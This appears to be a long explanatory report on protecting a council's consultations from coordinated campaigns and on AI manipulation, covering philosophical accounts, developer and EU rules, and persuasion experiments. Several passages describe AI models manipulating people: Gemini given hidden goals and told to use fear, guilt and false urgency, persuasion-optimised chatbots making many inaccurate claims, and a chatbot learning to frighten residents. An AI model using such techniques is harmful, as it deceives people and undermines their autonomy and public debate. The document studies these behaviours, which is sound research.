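Random selection protects the result by stopping a campaign from choosing how many of its members take part. Suppose a campaign has 300 members in a city with 400,000 adults. If all of them join an open consultation with 2,000 participants, they make up 15% of it. A panel of 100 drawn at random from all the city's adults has only about a 7% chance of including even one of them.

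In practice, most people decline such invitations. If only 5% of residents accept but every campaign member does, the council has to invite about 2,000 people to fill the panel, and the expected number of campaign members rises to 1.5, still only 1.5% of the panel. A more serious distortion is that people with free evenings accept more often than people who work nights. Paying participants, offering childcare, holding some sessions in the daytime and reserving places for groups that rarely accept would help. Even so, a small panel may include only one or two night workers.

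The sample must also come from a list of people rather than accounts. If a tenth of the accounts on the local social network are fake, about a tenth of a random sample of accounts will be fake too. An address list or electoral roll is safer, though each omits some residents.

Selvam and colleagues calculate that if only a random 1% of raters could rate each note, a manipulator would need a hundred times as many accounts. That would raise their estimated cost from about $30 to about $3,000 per note, which a well-funded campaign could still afford. A strict lottery would also leave a city's notes with too few ratings. X avoids this by letting everybody rate and comparing the result with ratings it has requested. This seems the best model for the city's notes tool, while the mediator's panel is small enough to fill entirely by lottery.

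### Paying people to be honest

All these defences try to identify or outnumber dishonest participants. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, tries to make honesty pay, even when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer then earns an information score:

information score = ln(actual frequency of the answer / predicted frequency)

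The predicted frequency is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. If 60% of residents say they support the charge and the average prediction is 50%, each supporter scores ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18. The score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

People have a reason to answer honestly because they tend to treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Suppose supporters predict on average that 55% of residents support the charge, while opponents predict 43%. A supporter who believes the 55% figure expects opponents' guesses to bring the average prediction below 55%, so she expects "support" to be surprisingly common. An opponent expects the same of "oppose". Each therefore expects an honest answer to score best, although one of them will be disappointed. If 60% of residents support the charge, for example, honest opponents score about −0.2.

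A second score encourages honest predictions by penalising inaccurate ones. For each possible answer, it multiplies the actual frequency by ln(predicted frequency / actual frequency), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a resident who predicts 50% when the true figure is 60% scores −0.02.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- There are enough participants that no single answer noticeably changes the frequencies.
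- People start from similar background beliefs, and those who share an opinion draw similar conclusions from it about everyone else.
- Each person expects the others to answer honestly. A group that agrees on a false answer can make it surprisingly common and profit from it.
- People care more about their score than about what the council does with the answers.

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a political dispute. A trader who expects the charge to cost him thousands won't accept a few pounds to give up a chance of stopping it. The truth serum doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, because it adds a reward separate from the outcome of the vote and works only if people care mostly about that reward. It would suit a survey where residents have little at stake, such as one asking how often they drive into the centre without needing to.

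The council also shouldn't use the scores to decide whose opinions to count. In the example, honest opponents lose points because residents overestimated how many opponents there were, which is no reason to give the opponents less say. People who find percentages difficult, or who mostly meet others like themselves, would lose points for similar reasons.

### Excluding suspects or giving them less weight

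A detector usually produces a suspicion, and the council must decide what to do with it. Suppose 100 opponents of the charge rate a compromise and the detector flags 20 of them. Twelve of those flagged are following a campaign's instructions and rated it 0. The other eight are night workers who honestly rated it 0.20. The 80 unflagged opponents honestly rated it 0.70, so the average among honest opponents is about 0.65.

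| Treatment of the 20 suspects | Measured average |
|---|---|
| Count them fully | 0.58 |
| Give them half weight | 0.63 |
| Exclude them | 0.70 |

Half weight comes closest to the true average here because the detector is often wrong. If 19 of the 20 were campaigners and only one was a night worker, the true average would be 0.69, and excluding them all would be much more accurate than giving them half weight. The engineers can estimate how often a flag is right by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, which is far better than choosing a weight by instinct.

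A resident who learns that the council has excluded her can appeal, but one whose rating counts for half may never find out. Telling her would probably make her furious, since few people would accept half a vote because software flagged them as suspicious. A campaign can also offset the reduced weight by recruiting twice as many accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. The council should do the same whether it excludes ratings or reduces their weight.

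Many cases need neither treatment. The council can calculate the result with and without the suspects, as X does when it checks whether a note's score depends on ratings from accounts that behave suspiciously alike. If the same statement wins both times, the council can count everyone without accusing anyone. If the winner changes, the council can delay the decision and check the suspects by phone or in person. It can also keep a suspect's arguments in the discussion while it checks whether to count her rating, because the shift worker's point about the night bus is worth answering whoever made it.

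Saboteurs could also exploit delays by submitting a burst of suspicious ratings to hold up a note they dislike. A few days of checking does little harm to a panel that meets over several weeks, but a note on a fast-spreading post loses most of its readers in that time. The notes tool therefore needs a short deadline, after which it relies on the ratings it has requested from randomly chosen residents.

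## Telling argument from manipulation

A resident's rating may be worth little if a chatbot manipulated her into it, even if she is a real person, is counted only once and reports exactly what she thinks. Defences against fake accounts won't detect this, because she really does hold the opinion by then. The council therefore also needs a rule about how its own systems may change people's minds.

Suppose the chatbot could send a resident any of these four messages:

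- **Sourced estimate:** Traffic inside the zone fell in eleven of twelve comparable cities, and here are the counts.
- **Selective statistic:** After a nearby city introduced a charge, its number 9 bus became 12 minutes faster. This is true, but the 9 improved more than any of the other 29 routes, and the average gain was two minutes.
- **Emotional story:** A nurse explains that her shift ends after the last bus, so she has to drive, and describes what the charge would do to her family's budget. She is real, and many night workers are in her position.
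- **Flood of claims:** One reply makes forty claims against the charge, most of them true, on the evening before a vote.

Two of the messages favour the charge and two oppose it. Most people would probably call the estimate fair and the flood unfair, but philosophers disagree about what the difference is.

### What makes an influence manipulative

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that some influences are not rational persuasion, coercion or manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is neither giving an argument nor making a threat, but few people would call it manipulation. This counts against the common view that manipulation sits on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion, because an influence can fall between the two without being manipulative.

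In perhaps the most influential account of manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulators influence decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The covertness explains what is wrong with the selective statistic, since the resident doesn't know about the other 29 routes.

Klenk gives counterexamples in both directions to the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Buyers may know why an estate agent baked cookies before a viewing and still be swayed by the smell. Some websites openly make cancelling a subscription exhausting. Conversely, people make many sound decisions through mental processes they never notice. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. If it is how a text was produced, every unlabelled AI reply is manipulative, even one that correctly gives the time of the last bus.

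A defender could reply that buyers who notice the cookies can discount the smell, and that the website obstructs a decision instead of influencing it. But neither reply works for the flood, which the resident can see. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, the obvious remedy is to teach people to spot it, which shifts the work from the manipulator to the victims.

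Another account is that manipulation bypasses reason, as when a guilt trip gets someone to donate to a charity. Klenk takes this to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, which makes the account too broad. A resident who asks when the last bus leaves and believes the answer hasn't deliberated. She has trusted a source, as people do for most of what they know. The account is also too narrow, because charm and peer pressure can work on people who are thinking hard. A resident who backs the charge because all her neighbours do may have carefully weighed the consequences of disagreeing.

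This account can also make any appeal to emotion look suspect. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, argues that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. It cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influences that bypass reason and influences that counter it. The first kind works outside a person's awareness, while the second stirs up a feeling that the person notices but that pulls against their considered judgement. The nurse's story needn't do either, since a resident may decide, after thinking it over, that the nurse's situation matters.

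Robert Noggle, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on manipulation, defines manipulation as trying to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Fear, for example, is faulty when it is out of proportion to the danger. This account handles emotional messages better than the others do. Sympathy for the nurse fits the facts, but if a message left residents terrified of losing their homes over a daily fee, their fear would not.

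The difficulty is deciding whose standard determines what is faulty. Noggle's original 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard, so a campaigner who sincerely thinks residents ought to be terrified isn't manipulating them by terrifying them. An independent standard avoids that result, but a neutral system can apply one only in part. The engineers can check whether a fear fits the published facts about the fee, but they can't call "the charge is unfair" a faulty belief without taking a side.

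Klenk mainly objects that Noggle's account requires an intention to trick someone. Some website software automatically tests two designs on visitors and keeps whichever sells more. If the winning design misleads customers, the owner has manipulated them without trying to mislead them.

Klenk therefore proposes that manipulation is a kind of indifference. An influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the person. A fraudster who poses as a parent's child in distress fits because he will use whatever works. The account also covers influencers without minds, since a method can have a function that no one intended. A "watch next" button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching rather than to show them reasons to watch.

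Klenk's account suits trained systems well, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose the council rewarded its chatbot for raising support for the charge, and the chatbot learned that the sourced estimate persuades the most residents. An honest adviser would send the same message, yet the chatbot's is manipulative on Klenk's account because the chatbot chose it for its effect. The message itself doesn't seem bad, but the chatbot would have sent a bad one if that had worked better. Klenk's account is therefore more useful for judging how a system chooses its messages than for judging a single message.

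Klenk acknowledges that his criterion might classify all generative AI as manipulative, in which case it would not help a designer. Wearing a suit to a job interview also seems to count as manipulation, unless the suit gives the employer a reason to hire the applicant by showing that they take the job seriously.

Since every account has counterexamples, a designer might combine them. Zachary Kenton and colleagues did this in 2021, counting an influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. Klenk objects that a combined list produces the false alarms of each part, and that different kinds of manipulation need different remedies. A label that says "written by AI" may help against hidden influence, but it does nothing about a guilt trip. These are good objections to a definition, but they matter less for a safety check, where a false alarm leads only to a closer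 look.

### Intent when nobody meant it

In people, intent separates a manipulator from someone who misleads by accident. An AI system may have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify. *Sophistry on Steroids*, a draft paper by McKenna, treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio, and attributes the intentions to whoever deploys it. That works if a campaign tells a model to frighten pensioners, but not if a chatbot learned to frighten residents because frightened residents kept talking to it, and its engineers neither knew nor wanted this.

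Micah Carroll and three co-authors addressed this problem in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which divides manipulation into four factors.

| Factor | Question about the city's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Would its reward rise if it changed residents' opinions or behaviour? |
| Intent | Does it act as if it were pursuing that reward? |
| Covertness | Are residents unaware of how it is trying to change them? |
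| Harm | Does the change leave them or others worse off? |

They call a system manipulative if it behaves as though it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. The words "as though" avoid any claim about the system's inner life. Engineers could test for this by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behavior changes. If the chatbot mentions road accidents only to parents, and stops once accidents no longer affect parents' opinions, it is acting as if it wanted to change those opinions.

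Under this definition, manipulation has to be covert, so the estate agent's cookies are a problem here too. A chatbot could also manipulate a resident for her own good, because the definition doesn't require harm.

Incentives are the easiest of the four to inspect, because the developer chose the reward. But developers can create an incentive without noticing, as OpenAI did when it added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training. An incentive to change people is also not manipulation in itself. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results has such an incentive, and may respond by teaching well.

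### Three tests a system could apply

A filter based only on wording will not reliably distinguish argument from manipulation. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. The following tests are instead based on how a message achieves its effect, and each draws on the accounts above.

Influence passes the disclosure test if it would still work once the resident knew how and why the system chose the message. In their guidance for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith similarly treat it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. The council could run the disclosure test by explaining the choice of message to half of a group of volunteers and comparing the message's effect on the two halves. The test will miss open manipulation, such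 as the guilt trip, and may fail a sound argument if people dismiss anything that comes from AI.

The endorsement test is whether the person would approve of the influence after thinking about it calmly and with full information. This should catch most guilt trips, but the influence may already have changed the person who is judging it. Klenk imagines an AI system that convinces its users that tricking them is legitimate, in which case their approval would prove nothing. People also tend to approve of flattery. Before residents use the chatbot, the engineers should therefore ask them which methods they would accept, or ask people on both sides who haven't used it.

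The false-claim test asks whether the same technique would work as well for a claim that isn't true. Its result can be written as a ratio:

discrimination = P(convinced | claim is true) / P(convinced | claim is false)

Suppose a technique convinces 40% of residents of true claims and 10% of false ones. The ratio is 4, so a resident who finds herself convinced has some evidence that the claim is true. If the technique convinces 40% in both cases, the ratio is 1, and being convinced gives her no evidence about whether the claim is true.

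This is the most neutral of the three tests, because the engineers don't need to know whether the charge is a good idea. They can try the technique on volunteers using facts that are already settled, then correct any mistakes they caused. But the test is unfair to simple testimony, because a false bus time would convince people just as well as a true one. The chatbot's record of being right protects them, not anything in the message, so the ratio has to cover a source's claims over time. It also can't apply directly to "the charge is unfair", only to the factual claims that support it.

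The four messages would probably fare as follows.

| Message | Survives disclosure? | Endorsed on reflection? | Works as well for a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced estimate | Yes | Yes | No, if people check the counts |
| Selective statistic | No | No | Yes |
| Emotional story | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless someone verifies it |
| Flood of claims | Partly | No | Mostly |

The estimate passes only because somebody can and does open the link. If no one ever checks, an invented source would work equally well.

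The selective statistic fails all three tests even though it is accurate. A resident who learned that the number 9 bus was the best of 30 routes would want the average instead. Like hand-picking shops that lost sales, the technique also works for false claims, because someone searching 30 routes would probably find one that had sped up even if most had slowed down.

Residents who learned why the chatbot chose the nurse's story would probably still care about her, and most would be glad to have heard from her. But an invented nurse might move them just as much. The chatbot should therefore use such a story only if someone has confirmed it, and should say how many workers are in the same position, which helps readers decide how much weight one case deserves. Banning emotional stories would be worse, because it would mainly silence people whose best evidence is their own experience.

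The flood of forty claims is manipulative even though each claim could be part of a fair argument. Suppose four are false and the resident has time to check five. If she chooses them at random, she has a 57% chance of finding no mistake, and she may then trust the rest. An adviser who wanted her to understand the case against the charge would have given her the three or four strongest points and offered more. But if she had asked for every known argument against the charge, the same forty claims would have been a reasonable answer. A tester therefore needs to know both what the resident asked for and what the chatbot wrote.

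### Advice that gains nothing from being accepted

These tests are meant to catch manipulation after training has produced it. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed removing one of its causes. Advice gets results only if people follow it, so training a system to get results also rewards it for making people follow its advice. Drexler suggested optimising the advice for the results it would have if people accepted it.

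Suppose a resident asks a chatbot how to spend less on travel, and an annual bus pass would save her 300. If the chatbot explains this plainly, 20% of people like her will buy one, compared with 60% if it exaggerates the fines for drivers.

| What the training rewards | Plain advice | Frightening advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected savings | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | 0.6 × 300 = 180 |
| Savings if she follows the advice | 300 | 300 |

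The first reward makes it worthwhile to frighten her, but the second does not depend on the probability of acceptance, so frightening her gains nothing. Drexler also suggests that a system should offer several options and explain the costs, benefits and risks of each, because people's preferences rarely reduce to a single number. The system would discard any option that was worse in every respect than another and let the person choose from the rest.

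Drexler points out that competition could undo all this. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will win even when it is harmful, just as false stories often attract more attention than true ones. A council has less need than a company to attract users to its chatbot, but it will probably build the chatbot on a commercial model, which may already have learned to please people.

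How engineers measure the savings can also bring the problem back. Suppose half the residents live near a bus stop and would save 500, while the other half would save only 100. If both groups are equally likely to buy the pass, the average saving among buyers is 300. The chatbot could raise that average to 500 by discouraging everyone who lives further away, but each of them would then miss out on saving 100. To prevent this, engineers have to estimate what would happen to every resident if she followed the advice, including those who are unlikely to follow it.

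A more basic limit is that the proposal suits advice about what to do better than it suits public argument. Scoring the advice "support the charge" by its results would be circular, as would grading residents by whether they end up on the right side. Drexler's method can therefore help the chatbot recommend a bus pass, or help councillors compare ways to reach a target they have already chosen, but it can't help the chatbot discuss whether the charge is fair.

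### Rules from researchers, lawmakers and developers

Four published rules take different approaches to manipulation, and they would treat the same chatbot differently.

| Rule | Does it require a harmful result? | A chatbot that exaggerates dangers to win support for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind researchers' definition | No | Manipulative |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Yes, significant harm | Probably not banned |
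| Anthropic's rules for Claude | No | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's 2025 red line | Not stated | Forbidden if targeted or done at scale |

The DeepMind researchers distinguish process harm from outcome harm, so they can object to manipulation even when it turns out well. They define an output as manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and as a result is likely to damage the person's ability to decide for herself. The definition depends on likely effects, so nobody has to prove what the system intended.

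They also acknowledge that real conversations usually mix argument with manipulation. A fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session. A checker should therefore flag particular tactics rather than judge the whole conversation, which would mean either excusing the shaming or condemning the evidence.

The EU's AI Act is narrower because it has to justify a legal ban. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

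The ban applies if the distortion is either the objective or the effect, so a company can't always escape it by saying it meant well. But the harm condition excludes many cases. If the chatbot frightens a resident into backing the charge, she has changed her opinion and may have signed a petition, but she hasn't suffered any obvious injury or financial loss. A lawyer could argue that thousands of such cases harm the public, but that would be much harder to prove than one person losing her savings to a scam. The condition makes sense for a law that can impose large fines, but it would be far too weak as a goal for a system meant to improve public argument.

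Anthropic's rules come closer to what the council needs. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would allow the nurse's story. It must not bribe people or exploit their psychological weaknesses. A separate rule against deception covers selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements, so Claude should not send the statistic about the number 9 bus without the average.

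These honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. If a campaigner asks for a one-sided leaflet, Claude isn't lying by writing it, because both of them know it isn't a statement of Claude's own views. Whether Claude should help someone manipulate others depends on Anthropic's rules about harm, which ask Claude to weigh harms against benefits. That leaves a gap for public discourse, since the residents who read the leaflet were not part of the conversation between Claude and the campaigner.

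OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which mostly describes how the company's models should behave, also prohibits using them, in any deployment, for targeted or scaled manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. This prohibition would cover a campaign that sent each resident a different frightening message. It doesn't explain how to tell a frightening message from a fair warning, so engineers would still need something like the three tests.

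Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models from six companies followed rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why a council should test for manipulation separately rather than relying on an overall score.

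### Good arguments from a single speaker

Even if the chatbot passes every test and gives residents only true, relevant and checkable reasons, it could still have too much influence. McKenna considers such a case, in which a company uses AI to give people real arguments for conclusions the company believes. People convinced by those arguments aren't being irrational. But AI can produce arguments in enormous quantities at little cost, and only a few companies can build the leading models. Those companies could come to dominate what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of reasons from which everyone else draws.

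Scale also stops individual biases from cancelling out. Suppose 1,000 human advisers each talk to 100 residents of a city, and each adviser slants the discussion by 5 points in a random direction. The average slant across the city will typically be about 0.16 points (5/√1,000). If one chatbot with a slant of 5 points talks to all 100,000 residents, the average slant is 5 points. No single conversation is more slanted than before, and residents who compared their conversations would notice nothing odd, because they had all heard the same thing.

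Askell and Carlsmith similarly worry that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's opinions more alike. The DeepMind researchers add that a chatbot can adjust to each reply, work gradually over a long period, and hold far more conversations than people could review.

One reply is that persuasion is difficult. McKenna cites research suggesting that people are naturally wary of being misled and that political campaigns usually have small effects. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will be irresistible, but the objection doesn't depend on that fear, because a small shift in the same direction across a city can decide a close vote. The experiments McKenna relies on also used models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer systems have out-argued expert humans.

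Another reply is that newspapers and broadcasters have long reached millions. But anyone can read a newspaper's front page and write a rebuttal, whereas the traders' association can't see what the chatbot told each resident. Competition between chatbots would help only if they made different arguments, which is doubtful if their developers train them on similar text. People can now download capable models, so the barrier to entry is lower than McKenna assumes, but they would still need to find an audience.

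A more promising reply is to have the chatbot present the best arguments on each side. That should prevent it from pushing the whole city in one direction, but it would still decide which arguments are best. If it never mentioned the night bus, 100,000 balanced conversations could leave the city unaware of the problem. The council could reduce this power by publishing the arguments the chatbot uses and letting residents add missing ones. The chatbot could also link to what supporters and opponents have written, so that residents don't have to rely only on its account of each side's views.

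McKenna also discusses the worry that ready-made AI summaries could weaken people's understanding, because people might stop constructing and examining arguments for themselves. The worry is based on John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. McKenna is unsure about it, because nobody has explained step by step why summaries would make people stop arguing. If the worry is right, that would be a reason for the chatbot to sometimes ask a resident what she thinks the strongest objection is before giving her one.

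The political objection is harder to answer, because even if everyone agreed on the conditions for acceptable persuasion, they would disagree about whether a particular system met them. In McKenna's example, health officials use AI to encourage people to accept a new vaccine, and sceptics campaign against the technology because they dispute the officials' view of the risks. The council would face the same reaction if it used its chatbot to win support for the charge. Opponents would have to trust the council's judgement about which of its own arguments were sound. They would need much less trust in the council if the chatbot only answered residents' questions and the campaigning was left to councillors, who have to face an election.

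## Measuring manipulation and the effects of training for persuasion

A council that forbids its chatbot to manipulate residents still has to check whether the chatbot manipulates them. Its engineers can measure propensity, which is how often the chatbot uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do. A chatbot that tried to frighten every resident but convinced nobody would have high propensity and no efficacy. If the two reliably rose together, the engineers could search transcripts for manipulative techniques before release and skip expensive experiments on people.

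### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind looked for such a link in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026. Its researchers ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, with 10,101 participants in total. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three ways to learn more:

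- talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques
- talking to Gemini 3 Pro with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and with orders not to deceive or invent misinformation
- turning over static information cards

The cards were slanted too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material.

In the policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictional civic group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional supplements and could consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

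| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: moved much further towards own side | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: moved much further towards own side | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
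| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: moved much further towards own side | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Only people who started on the opposite side from the model or cards could switch sides. The rest counted as moving further if they covered at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

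On policy and finance, both versions of Gemini changed opinions more than the cards did. They also got more people to sign petitions and stake their bonuses, but the differences in donations and requests for a financial adviser could be due to chance. In health, the model told to manipulate made more people switch opinions, while the one with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. This weak result could be because participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, or because the health cards, which quoted supposed focus-group members, were unusually persuasive.

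Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to act, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A council therefore can't assume that a model that passed a test on American investors will be safe with its own residents.

The study's efficacy measure counts a participant persuaded by a sound argument the same as one swayed by fear, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from manipulation. The researchers had to look at what Gemini wrote to find that out.

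### Why a list of forbidden techniques is not enough

A second language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

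Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal and no such instructions. Using these techniques more than three times as often made little difference to how many people switched sides on policy. The rates were 49% and 46%, a gap that could easily be chance.

People changed their beliefs less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them at once. For example, Gemini may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

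The counts are also uncertain. The judging model classified 94.8% of clear cases correctly, but only 57.3% of a harder set with many borderline cases. On a small sample, experts agreed only weakly with the model, though more than they agreed with laypeople.

Now suppose the council rewards its chatbot for raising support for the charge and tries to keep it honest with a penalty:

reward = rise in support − λ × number of listed techniques

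Here λ is the size of the penalty. The chatbot can choose among three replies.

| Reply | Rise in support | Listed techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the danger of traffic fumes | 6 | 1 |
| Cites the number 9 bus, the best of 30 routes | 6 | 0 |
| Gives the average for all 30 routes | 2 | 0 |

Any penalty above zero stops the chatbot from exaggerating the danger, but it then picks the number 9 bus, however large λ is, because selective evidence isn't on the list. Adding it would help only if the judge could recognise it, which requires information about the other 29 routes. A chatbot trained against a judge that is unreliable on borderline cases will also tend to learn borderline wording.

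The penalty is still worth having, because frightening a resident wrongs him even if it doesn't persuade him. But this goal's main fault is that it rewards persuasion at all. The engineers should remove that reward and test the chatbot's effects on people separately from its techniques.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of the subject helps explain why Gemini didn't need the techniques. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with a total UK sample of 76,977. The models tried to persuade people of a given position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

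Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 2.94 percentage points more than reading a 200-word message from it, an increase of 41%. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also worked better than telling the model to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the strategies Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional checkable claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

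About 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than inaccurate, but the share fell when models gave more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. In the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims in about ten minutes, compared with roughly one in an average conversation. A chatbot that learned to persuade the city's residents would probably drift towards making forty claims.

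Several comparisons in the study show how training and instructions affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training it to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
| OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
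| Telling it to fabricate information | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 |

For the first row, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Nobody asked the system to be less accurate, but the score included no penalty for inaccuracy.

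The third row is more worrying for anyone who buys a model instead of training one, because it suggests that a company can make a model more persuasive and less accurate without its customers knowing why. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the likely cause of the difference is OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to show which part mattered.

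The last row suggests that falsehood wasn't what persuaded people. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, an author of the study, likewise told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, the council could insist on accuracy without making the chatbot much less able to convince people of true claims.

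### Persuading voters

Hause Lin and colleagues tested similar conversations on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Chatbots that argued for the candidate a voter had liked less moved voters towards that candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

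These chatbots also persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and they had instructions to be truthful. But in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two political communication researchers, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who think AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know".

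This is a problem for neutrality even if no one intends it. Suppose the city gave supporters and opponents of the charge identical chatbots to argue their cases. If the model had better information about air quality than about small shops, it might invent figures for the traders and cite real ones for the cyclists. The engineers should therefore compare the two sides' arguments for error rate as well as length and strength.

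### Whether truth has an advantage

Persuasive chatbots would be less dangerous if people were much easier to convince of true claims than false ones, because people's beliefs would gradually become more accurate even if honest and dishonest chatbots competed to persuade them. Conspiracy theories are a convenient way to test whether people are easier to convince of the truth, since most are false and many people are unsure about them.

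In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% among 2,190 people who had believed one, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues found a reduction again and also tested whether AI could increase belief. Each of the 3,996 American participants discussed a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Standard GPT-4o gave similar results.

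The technique barely favors true claims over false ones when judged by the average change in belief, but it favors them more when judged by very large changes. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it, a ratio of about 2.3 on the false-claim test. Most of the theories were false, so a resident whose mind a chatbot has completely changed has slightly better evidence that the chatbot was right than one who has merely become less sure.

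People did not seem to notice when a chatbot misled them, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect it. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and said it told them more they hadn't heard before, when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it. But in an analysis that combined all four experiments and left out conversations where the model didn't follow instructions, the model that argued against the theory got slightly better ratings.

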